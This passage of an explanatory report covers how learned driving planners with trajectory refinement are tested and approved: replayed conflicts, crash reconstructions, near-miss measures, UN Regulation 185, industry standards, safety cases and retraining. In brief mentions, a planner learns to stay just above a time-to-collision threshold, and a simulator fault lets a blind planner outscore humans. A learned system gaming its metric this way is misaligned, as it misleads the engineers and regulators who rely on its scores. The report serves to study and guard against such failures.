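None of the crash studies above assigned planners at random or isolated a planner change in any other way. Waymo hopes to examine shorter periods as its mileage grows, but that would still be a before-and-after comparison. The closest physical test, the dummy-pedestrian trial by Luo and colleagues, isolated the planner, but it took place on a closed track and had far too few runs to estimate a crash rate.

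### Replaying real conflicts

A developer can also take recorded conflicts, such as a car cutting in, and simulate each one with and without refinement. This supplies the missing term in the formula, at least approximately, and needs far less driving because both versions are tested in the same situations.

Suppose a developer replays 1,000 conflicts with refinement off and again with it on, and collisions fall from 40 to 25. If the two results came from separate samples, the difference could be due to chance. But replaying the same conflicts also shows which outcomes changed. If refinement prevented 30 collisions and caused 15 new ones, that difference would be statistically significant. Engineers could also study the 15 new collisions, which the totals alone would not reveal.

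The weak point, as in benchmarks with recorded traffic, is that the driver behind responds to the original plan, not the refined one. The execution interface also matters. Zhu and colleagues found that changing the controller reversed the gain from RL. The recordings contain only the old planner's conflicts. A new planner that drives closer to parked cars will create conflicts that aren't in the recordings, so the developer also needs a sample of ordinary driving.

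*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) is an early example of the general approach. It covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board, and adds simulated collisions for cases in which the operator took over and might have prevented one. In these data, the Waymo car rear-ended another vehicle only once, in a simulation where the other driver had cut in and immediately braked. The simulations remove the human operator but leave the planner unchanged. A test of refinement would keep the operator out of both simulations and switch only the module.

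The experiment that switched off CLRE's collision test was an on-off comparison of this kind. But its routes were artificial, so the result doesn't show how often such conflicts arise on real roads.

### Reconstructing past crashes

Serious crashes are so rare that a fleet may record only a handful, but human drivers have had many more. Engineers can reconstruct one of these past crashes in simulation from the available evidence, replace one of the vehicles with the automated car, and see whether the crash still happens.

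Waymo simulated fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its car in place of one of the drivers. The car avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because an automated car that obeys the speed limit won't start a crash caused by speeding or drunk driving. The second is a harder test of the driving, because someone else creates the danger.

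Both figures are for the whole system. To measure the effect of refinement, Waymo would have to rerun the same crashes with the module off. If the car still avoided 82% as the responder, refinement made no difference to that total. If it avoided 70%, refinement accounts for 12 percentage points.

Testing a planner on reconstructed human crashes assumes that they resemble the crashes the automated car will have. This assumption can fail because past human crashes don't include those that only an automated car would cause, for example by stopping suddenly for a shadow. A planner could therefore do very well in the reconstructions and still cause a new kind of crash on the road.

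### Counting near misses

Near misses are frequent enough to give quick results. If a fleet has 90 encounters per million miles in which a collision is less than a second away, the formula above requires only about 4 million miles per version. Waymo's fleet drives that in a week. According to the 2020 Waymo paper, low-severity events are also frequent enough, and its 6.1 million miles were sufficient to detect moderate to large differences in their frequency.

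The number of crashes is the number of near misses multiplied by the chance that a near miss turns into a crash:

crashes = near misses × P(crash | near miss)

Near misses can stand in for crashes only if the last term is the same for both versions, and refinement could easily change it. A smoother like ECO reduces harsh braking by design, even where it barely reduces collisions. A developer who counted harsh braking as a near miss could therefore report a large but false safety gain. A search like TOAD can have a related problem if its scorer rewards a certain time to collision, because the planner may learn to stay just above that threshold. This would reduce the number of near misses without making the remaining encounters safer.

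Some researchers extrapolate from near misses to crashes. They count how often the time to collision falls below each of several thresholds, fit a curve to the counts and extend it to zero. Say there are 900 encounters per million miles below 1.5 seconds, 90 below 1 second and 9 below half a second. The count falls by a factor of ten with each half-second, so the predicted rate at zero is 0.9 crashes per million miles. But if the developer has data only for the first threshold and assumes the factor, a small error in it greatly changes the prediction. A factor of 8 instead of 10 gives about 1.8 crashes, twice as many, and the developer wants to measure a difference of only 20%.

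Minor contacts are a compromise because they are real collisions and fairly common, but they may be a poor guide to injury risk. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. A planner that scrapes fewer kerbs may be no better at avoiding a child. Before relying on any such measure, a developer should check in older data that versions with fewer near misses or scrapes also had fewer injury crashes.

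### When one kind of crash replaces another

A planner change can prevent one kind of crash and cause another. A car that brakes earlier at junctions may hit fewer crossing vehicles but be hit from behind more often. This needs watching at Waymo, whose improvement over human drivers varies by crash type. On the hub, airbag crashes between vehicles at junctions are 95% below the human benchmark (12 against 241), while front-to-rear airbag crashes are 41% below it (34 against 57). Teoh and colleagues found that drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven ones, though the interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often.

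Suppose a new planner halved the 12 junction crashes and added six front-to-rear ones. The total would stay the same, but the injuries might well differ. Reporting each crash type separately would reveal the change, but it would also split the data into small groups. Teoh and colleagues report a rate of crashes with cyclists 19% above the human rate, based on three crashes, with an interval from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Finding "no significant increase" in a group that small gives little reassurance. Testing many groups can also produce false differences. If two identical planners were compared on 11 independent crash types, the usual test would find at least one difference 43% of the time.

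Ratios that don't require mileage can hide the exchange altogether. Jang compares how often automated cars strike another vehicle from behind with how often another vehicle strikes them from behind. The ratio is 1 for human drivers and 0.12 for automated cars in the more serious crashes. If a new planner braked abruptly and got hit more often, the ratio would fall further and look like an improvement. Jang acknowledges this problem but finds no sign of it in the current data, since automated cars in rear-end crashes were not stationary more often than human-driven ones.

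A developer can limit these problems by naming, before the trial, the one outcome that should fall and the few that must not rise. If the new planner brakes earlier, rear-end crashes should be among those that must not rise. Airbag data alone would not be enough to check this, because detecting a 20% rise in front-to-rear airbag crashes would take about 3.4 billion miles of driving with each version of the planner. The developer would have to combine a count of minor rear-end contacts from a randomised trial with replays in which the simulated driver behind reacts to the braking.

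## How is a vehicle with a learned planner approved for the road?

Authorities approve a vehicle type or its whole driving system, and they examine a learned planner only as part of that. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves the vehicle type or driving system before sale. New UN rules from June 2026 rely mainly on a safety case and less on fixed pass-or-fail tests. An approval covers the software that the authority assessed, so retraining the planner means repeating at least part of the assessment.

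### Type approval and self-certification

Under type approval, an authority checks a type of vehicle or part against a regulation before the manufacturer may sell it. In a draft revision of the UN agreement behind this system, published by the European Commission (2015), the authority first declares that the submitted type conforms to the regulation. The manufacturer then certifies that every vehicle or part it sells is identical to that type. Countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer with a Dutch approval does not need to repeat the approval in Japan.

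The US system has no such first step. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry association, explains that the law requires federal safety standards to be objective and measurable, and that manufacturers use them to certify their own vehicles. NHTSA acts mainly after vehicles are on the road, through enforcement and defect investigations. Objective standards work well for a seat belt, which a laboratory can pull with a set force to see whether it holds. A planner is harder to test this way. If a standard specified a white truck 60 metres ahead, a developer could train the network on exactly that scene and learn little about how it handles others.

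An authority could in principle approve a driving system separately from the car. In October 2026, the UK and its approval agency, the VCA, set out first thoughts on treating driving systems as "separate technical units", as regulators already do with some lighting and tyres. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules, the UK and the VCA expect this to avoid repeated assessments when several carmakers buy the same system. They also expect difficulty splitting the requirements between supplier and carmaker, and suppliers might withhold information. Their paper suggests validating the system in actual vehicles. Zhu and colleagues' tests are a good reason not to approve a planner without the car it will drive, because a different controller turned a planner's gain into a loss.

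### What the new UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). They share a technical foundation but differ in legal force, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account, explains:

| | R185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding in countries that apply it | A template that each country may adopt |
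| Who takes part | The EU, Japan, South Korea and other type-approval countries | A broader group that includes the US, China and Canada |
| Who reviews the safety case | The type-approval authority | An authority or assessor, depending on the country |
| When it takes effect | About 30 January 2027, unless too many countries object | When a country writes it into its own rules |

No authority can grant an R185 approval in 2026. The treaty notice for the regulation (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July, and countries have six months to object. If more than a fifth of them do, the regulation fails. Otherwise it enters into force on the day the period ends. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, about a month after the vote.

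Both rules cover Level 3 systems and above, so the same learned planner in a Level 2 car falls under other regulations.

#### How safe is safe enough?

The system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the draft GTR gave no way to measure this, and quotes NHTSA's admission that the necessary data and methods do not yet exist. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation that often disagrees with the industry, also says the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria.

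In May 2026, the UK proposed guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records two options, one based on a reference driver and the other on required behaviours. Suppose the reference driver is travelling at 15 m/s, reacts in one second and then brakes at 6 m/s², stopping after 33.75 metres. If a stopped truck comes into view 40 metres away, a car that hits it has failed. At 30 metres, the reference driver also hits the truck, at 6.7 m/s, so a collision at that speed would not count against the car. In the cases that are hardest for a planner, the result therefore depends on the choice of reference driver. A reference driver who reacts in half a second would stop after 26.25 metres, and the same collision would be a failure.

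#### Management, tests and the safety case

Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Auditors inspect the company's safety management system, which is its procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicles leave service. For a learned planner, an auditor might ask who decides which recordings go into the training data, or who can block a release when the driving score has gone up but braking has become harsher.

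Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and real-world tests, and show that the simulation is credible. The draft GTR even asked for the qualifications of the people who run it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation finds this excessive and wants assessors to judge the simulator's outputs instead. Staff qualifications are weak evidence, but the outputs need close inspection. Wei and colleagues found a fault in NAVSIM, caused by ordinary numerical software, that let a planner with no information about traffic outscore human drivers. An assessor could look for such faults by asking for the software versions, the score of a deliberately blind planner, and a comparison of simulated braking with braking measured on a track.

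The safety case describes the system and its safety concept, and organises the results into claims, arguments and evidence. The draft GTR called for an independent review but did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment so that safety cases do not become "unreviewed self-attestations". An outside reviewer is particularly useful for trajectory refinement, because the developers who tuned the scorer probably also chose many of the test scenes and may have overlooked the same situations in both.

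Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests. Guidance that the European Commission proposed in April 2026 would let them test in simulation, and inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). According to another proposal, judging whether the scenes in a safety case are varied enough involves the environment, the required behaviours, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, and no single one of these can establish coverage. Neither proposal sets a number of scenes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the test space is effectively infinite, and manufacturers do need some idea of when they have tested enough, but a fixed list of scenes would invite developers to train on it.

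The UK also reported in October 2026 that some requirements in R185 have no matching provision for assessing them. A guidance document submitted in November may help authorities apply the rules consistently, but nobody can know how strict R185 is until authorities have judged several real cases.

#### After the vehicle is on the road

Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, report serious events quickly and describe wider trends periodically. Each vehicle also needs a data storage system. The draft GTR included towing as one reporting threshold. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that minor sensor damage can immobilise an automated car, and Jang's tow counts support this.

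The European Commission has suggested adding measures that give earlier warning than crashes do. In a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, it tested how well the distance to the vehicle ahead separates crashes from normal driving. The area under the curve was 0.883, which means the measure ranks a random crash as riskier than a random normal drive about 88% of the time. Time to collision reached 0.832. Both measures give useful warnings but, like other counts of near misses, they can improve without a fall in crashes.

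### What do the rules say about machine learning?

R185 and GTR 26 are technology-neutral, so a planner has to meet the same safety goal whether engineers wrote its rules or a network learned them. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement by the European suppliers' association CLEPA, stresses this neutrality. However, the draft GTR contained a statement on the use of AI, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a request from CLEPA and the carmakers' association OICA to clarify it.

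Specific requirements for end-to-end planners are still under discussion. In October 2026, Japan proposed identifying the problems with such systems first, then discussing whether they need their own requirements, and only then amending the text. Japan is concerned that the systems' decisions are hard to inspect, their results are hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find. A separate UN group is drafting a reference document on AI, whose planned topics include traceability and treating training data as a safety-relevant engineering product (GlobalAutoRegs has the drafting agenda).

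UN News's summary of the requirements includes data recording but no duty to explain individual decisions. The nearest thing to such a duty is in guidance that the standards body SAE proposed in May 2026. If the system was involved in a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests, the manufacturer would have to find and explain the root cause. If the system helped cause the collision, the manufacturer would also have to show, before approval, how it had dealt with the causes. The proposal would not require an explanation for a near miss, such as when a planner brakes late and stops 10 centimetres short of a truck.

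### What the industry standards add

Manufacturers use technical standards to organise the evidence in a safety case. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and each addresses a different way in which a planner with refinement can go wrong:

| Standard and edition | Main subject | A question it raises about refinement |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems | What happens if the computer freezes and sends the controller an old trajectory? |
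| ISO 21448:2022 | Hazards without a fault, such as limits of sensors and algorithms | In which scenes does a working scorer prefer a dangerous gap? |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Safety of AI components, including their data | Do the training data contain enough trucks stopped at night? |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Design, verification and validation of a complete automated driving system | Does the refined plan remain safe with the real controller, sensors and fallback? |
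| UL 4600, third edition (2023) | Content and assessment of safety cases for autonomous products | What evidence would show that the argument for refinement is wrong? |

For a learned planner, ISO/PAS 8800 fills the most obvious gap in the two older ISO standards because it covers how to specify and check data and training. ISO/TS 5083 covers the system around the network. UL 4600 is the most useful for reviewing the safety argument. It prompts developers to consider hazards they might have forgotten, but largely leaves them to choose the tests and the acceptable level of risk.

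None of the five contains a test that can prove a planner is safe. Two developers could follow all of them and still set very different limits on, for example, how often the scorer may overrate a plan, so an authority has to examine the limits as well as the paperwork. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants compliance with established standards to count as meeting the matching parts of the UN rules. That would avoid duplicate work on management procedures, but authorities would still need evidence of how a particular network drives.

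### The EU, the UK, the US and China

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already provides for EU type approval of the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. An amendment dated 3 March (European Commission, 2026) makes manufacturers responsible for extending their safety management to suppliers and service providers. This matters when a carmaker buys its planner, because the supplier may hold the training data and the records of failed tests. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add R185 to its type-approval system soon.

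In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate authorisation for self-driving vehicles and makes a company responsible for how they drive. The Act requires safety principles intended to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, the government said it intended to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

The US has no federal safety standard specifically for automated driving. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start their own process for incorporating GTR 26, and may give reasons if they find they cannot. So far, NHTSA has begun work on voluntary guidance, with comments due by 31 July 2027, and issued interim guidance on exemptions for commercial deployment. It is also seeking to renew its crash-reporting programme and simplify the reports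 (NHTSA, 2026). Consumer Reports wants those reports to include the miles driven. State and local authorities also oversee operations on their roads.

China's mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. China's representative described the national rules as an extension of the draft GTR with more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). Under one of these provisions, if the user of a Level 3 system does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A developer whose only fallback is to brake in lane would have to add one that can change lanes and stop at the roadside.

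### A safety case for adding refinement

A safety-case pattern is a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. In March 2026, researchers published patterns for SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model that plans from camera images and can also follow instructions in ordinary language. Instructions can be unsafe or misunderstood, so the safety case needs claims about both hazards. For example, the car has to refuse if a passenger asks it to turn left into a closed road. Developers who use a pattern are less likely to omit these claims, but they still have to supply the evidence.

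The same approach works for trajectory refinement. Suppose an authority has approved a driverless taxi for city streets at up to 50 km/h, and the developer now wants to add a search like TOAD between the planner and the runtime filter. The top claim could be:

*On its approved streets, the taxi is no more likely to injure anyone with refinement on than with refinement off.*

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Fact that would defeat it |
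|---|---|---|
| Refinement does not make driving more dangerous in foreseeable situations | Closed-loop tests of the same scenes with refinement on and off, using the taxi's own controller and traffic that reacts, with a sample repeated on a track | In one kind of scene, such as narrow streets, refinement causes more injuries than it prevents |
| The taxi stays safe when refinement produces a bad plan, a late one or none | A proof about the runtime filter within stated limits, and tests in which engineers deliberately send faulty plans | A trajectory can reach the controller without passing the filter |
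| The developer would notice unexpected harm and reverse the change | A gradual release to randomly chosen taxis, limits set in advance, a record of each taxi's software, and practice in restoring the old version | In a drill, a planted fault passes the agreed limit and nobody reacts |

The argument is also valid only if the safety case for the original taxi still holds. If in-service reports have since shown that the original hits cyclists too often, a modified taxi that is no worse is still not safe enough.

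The first claim is hard to support because it takes so many replays. Suppose a serious conflict happens once every 1,000 miles, and the developer replays 3,000 representative conflicts without refinement causing a new crash severe enough to deploy an airbag. With 95% confidence, refinement then causes fewer than one such crash per 1,000 conflicts, or one per million miles. But Waymo's taxis have only 0.29 airbag crashes per million miles from all causes, so the 3,000 clean replays don't rule out that refinement would more than quadruple that rate. Showing that refinement adds less than a tenth of Waymo's rate would take about 100,000 clean replays, even with a perfect simulator.

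This is why the case needs the other two claims. The runtime filter protects against bad plans that the replays missed, but only if it detects the relevant object. The second claim therefore also needs tests in conditions that could blind both the filter and the planner, such as low sun. The gradual release limits how many people an undetected problem can hurt. It can't make the first few injuries acceptable, so a developer shouldn't use it to make up for weak tests.

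A reviewer can also use the last column of the table to plan an inspection. For the second claim, the reviewer might trace every software path to the controller, including those used for parking and for recovery after a stop. One path that bypasses the filter would weaken the case more than a small drop in the driving score.

### Should approval require an account of individual decisions?

The best reason to require an explanation of a learned planner's decisions is that every car in a fleet may run the same weights, whereas one human driver's mistake is weak evidence about other drivers. If a taxi drives into a white trailer, the authority has to know quickly whether the other taxis would do so too. Crash statistics accumulate too slowly for that, and a new model has none. France argued that transparency is the basis for trust in AI and that authorities must be able to check that AI works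 properly, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Japan's concern about finding the causes of accidents also supports requiring explanations. People who are injured may also reasonably want more than a statement that the car is safe on average.

Opponents can reply that a manufacturer could satisfy an explanation requirement with sensible sentences and leave the driving unchanged, since the text a driving VLA writes may have little influence on its trajectory. An authority might also reject a safer planner because its decisions are harder to describe. Human drivers get their licences by showing that they can drive, although they often can't say why they braked. On this view, the authority should look at results, and at whether the company finds and fixes its mistakes.

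Supporters of this second position disagree about how to regulate companies' internal procedures. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that rules for these procedures depend on personal judgement and set no minimum level of performance, so it prefers measurable requirements for the vehicle. Consumer Reports doubts that a company's own documents are enough without independent checks. Both objections have merit, since a careful procedure can still produce a dangerous network, but testing outcomes before release can't cover rare crashes.

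Detailed records also raise legal and privacy concerns. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation fears that safety cases and internal analyses could be used as evidence against manufacturers in US courts. Engineers who expect this may write down less. Recordings detailed enough to reconstruct a decision may also show passengers and passers-by, so any rule that requires keeping them needs to limit who can see them and for how long.

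Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as an account of a decision. A written reason for every decision would be easy to produce but hard to check, so an account that an investigator can test is more valuable. Suppose the taxi's log contains the sensor data, the software version, the original plan, the refined plan and the scorer's ratings. The investigator can rerun the same software, changing one thing at a time. If the taxi brakes in time when the trailer is red but not when it is white, the investigator has found a cause and can use it to predict what other taxis will do. If the original plan would have stopped the taxi and the refined one did not, the fault lies in the refinement or its scorer.

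The evidence favours requiring this kind of account for collisions and serious near misses, both in testing and on the road. SAE's proposed guidance already takes a similar approach to collisions in testing. Requiring an account of every ordinary decision would produce vast amounts of data that nobody would examine. These accounts cannot replace evidence of outcomes, because a planner whose decisions are fully explained may still crash too often.

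Even this limited duty would be difficult to meet with some networks. For a diffusion planner, the log has to include the random starting numbers, or the replay may give a different trajectory. An investigator may also find that no single change prevents the crash. The investigator should then report the cause as unknown, and the authority has to decide whether to restrict the fleet until the developer can show that the same conditions no longer cause a crash. An approval rule should specify in advance what happens in that case, because manufacturers will otherwise be tempted to offer the most convenient explanation.

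### What happens when the network is retrained?

In regulated safety systems, the developer trains the network, freezes its weights and installs the same version in every car, so the cars do not learn while they drive. Retraining creates a new version. According to a UN paper on AI in vehicles, the new version needs to be verified, validated and assessed again, then released through a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates. The UN working party likewise took the view in 2022 that new versions of approval-relevant AI software are subject to approval.

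For a type-approved taxi whose planner brakes late for white trailers, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer adds recordings of white trailers, retrains the network and freezes the result.
2. The manufacturer works out which approved functions the change could affect. With an end-to-end network, that could be all the driving.
3. It repeats the affected tests and updates the safety case.
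4. The approval authority assesses the change and decides whether to extend the approval, ask for more evidence or require a new one.
5. The manufacturer gives the software a new identification where required, installs it gradually and keeps a way back to the old version.

The second step is the most contentious. Since retraining can change every weight, a cautious authority would want all the tests repeated. A manufacturer with monthly updates would want to repeat only those for white trailers. The sensible amount lies in between and depends on what has changed:

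| What the developer changes | Evidence that can still hold | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's weights | The proof about a separate runtime filter, tests of brakes and tyres | Closed-loop and track tests, analyses of the network's features, tests of refinement on the new plans |
| Scorer's weights | Tests of the planner with refinement off | On-off comparisons, searches for overrated plans |
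| Runtime filter | Analyses of the planner's network | The proof, tests with faulty plans, all closed-loop tests |

Even the first row has an exception, because some filters use the planner's own lane detection, as the newer one by Bansal and colleagues does. Retraining the planner could then break an assumption of the filter's proof even if the filter is unchanged. Refinement can also get worse when only the planner changes, because the search starts from new plans that the scorer may rate less accurately.

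In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system, in which authorities would audit how a company handles data, development, testing, changes and monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that this is meant to avoid product-specific AI tests and re-approval of model updates. The strongest reason for the proposal is that fixes would reach the road sooner. If the fix for white trailers has to wait six months for an authority's approval, the old planner will keep braking late during that time.

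But a good management system can't guarantee that a particular update is harmless, and an audit of the company's procedures would not reveal an unintended change in how the car drives. A safer compromise would let the manufacturer release updates without prior approval only within limits the authority had agreed to beforehand. For example, an update might have to pass a fixed set of regression tests and new tests the developers had never seen, without changing where or how fast the car may drive. A new refinement method, or a planner trained by RL instead of imitation, would still need the authority's approval.

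In September 2026, the UN working party also adopted amendments on software identification and updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The proposal behind them would let manufacturers apply for approvals that distinguish the software in vehicles already on the road from the software in new ones, while avoiding duplicate tests where possible (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026)). This could help when new cars have a different camera, since the same planner would then receive different inputs and might need two sets of closed-loop tests.

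The European Commission has proposed explicitly linking problems found on the road to corrective action and a review of the approval, along with requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. If every taxi turned out to have a problem with white trailers, the authority could then reconsider the approval while the manufacturer restored an older version or kept the taxis off the affected roads. The US has no federal approval to review. The manufacturer is responsible for certifying that new vehicles meet the existing standards, and NHTSA can investigate a retrained planner as a possible safety defect once it is on the road.
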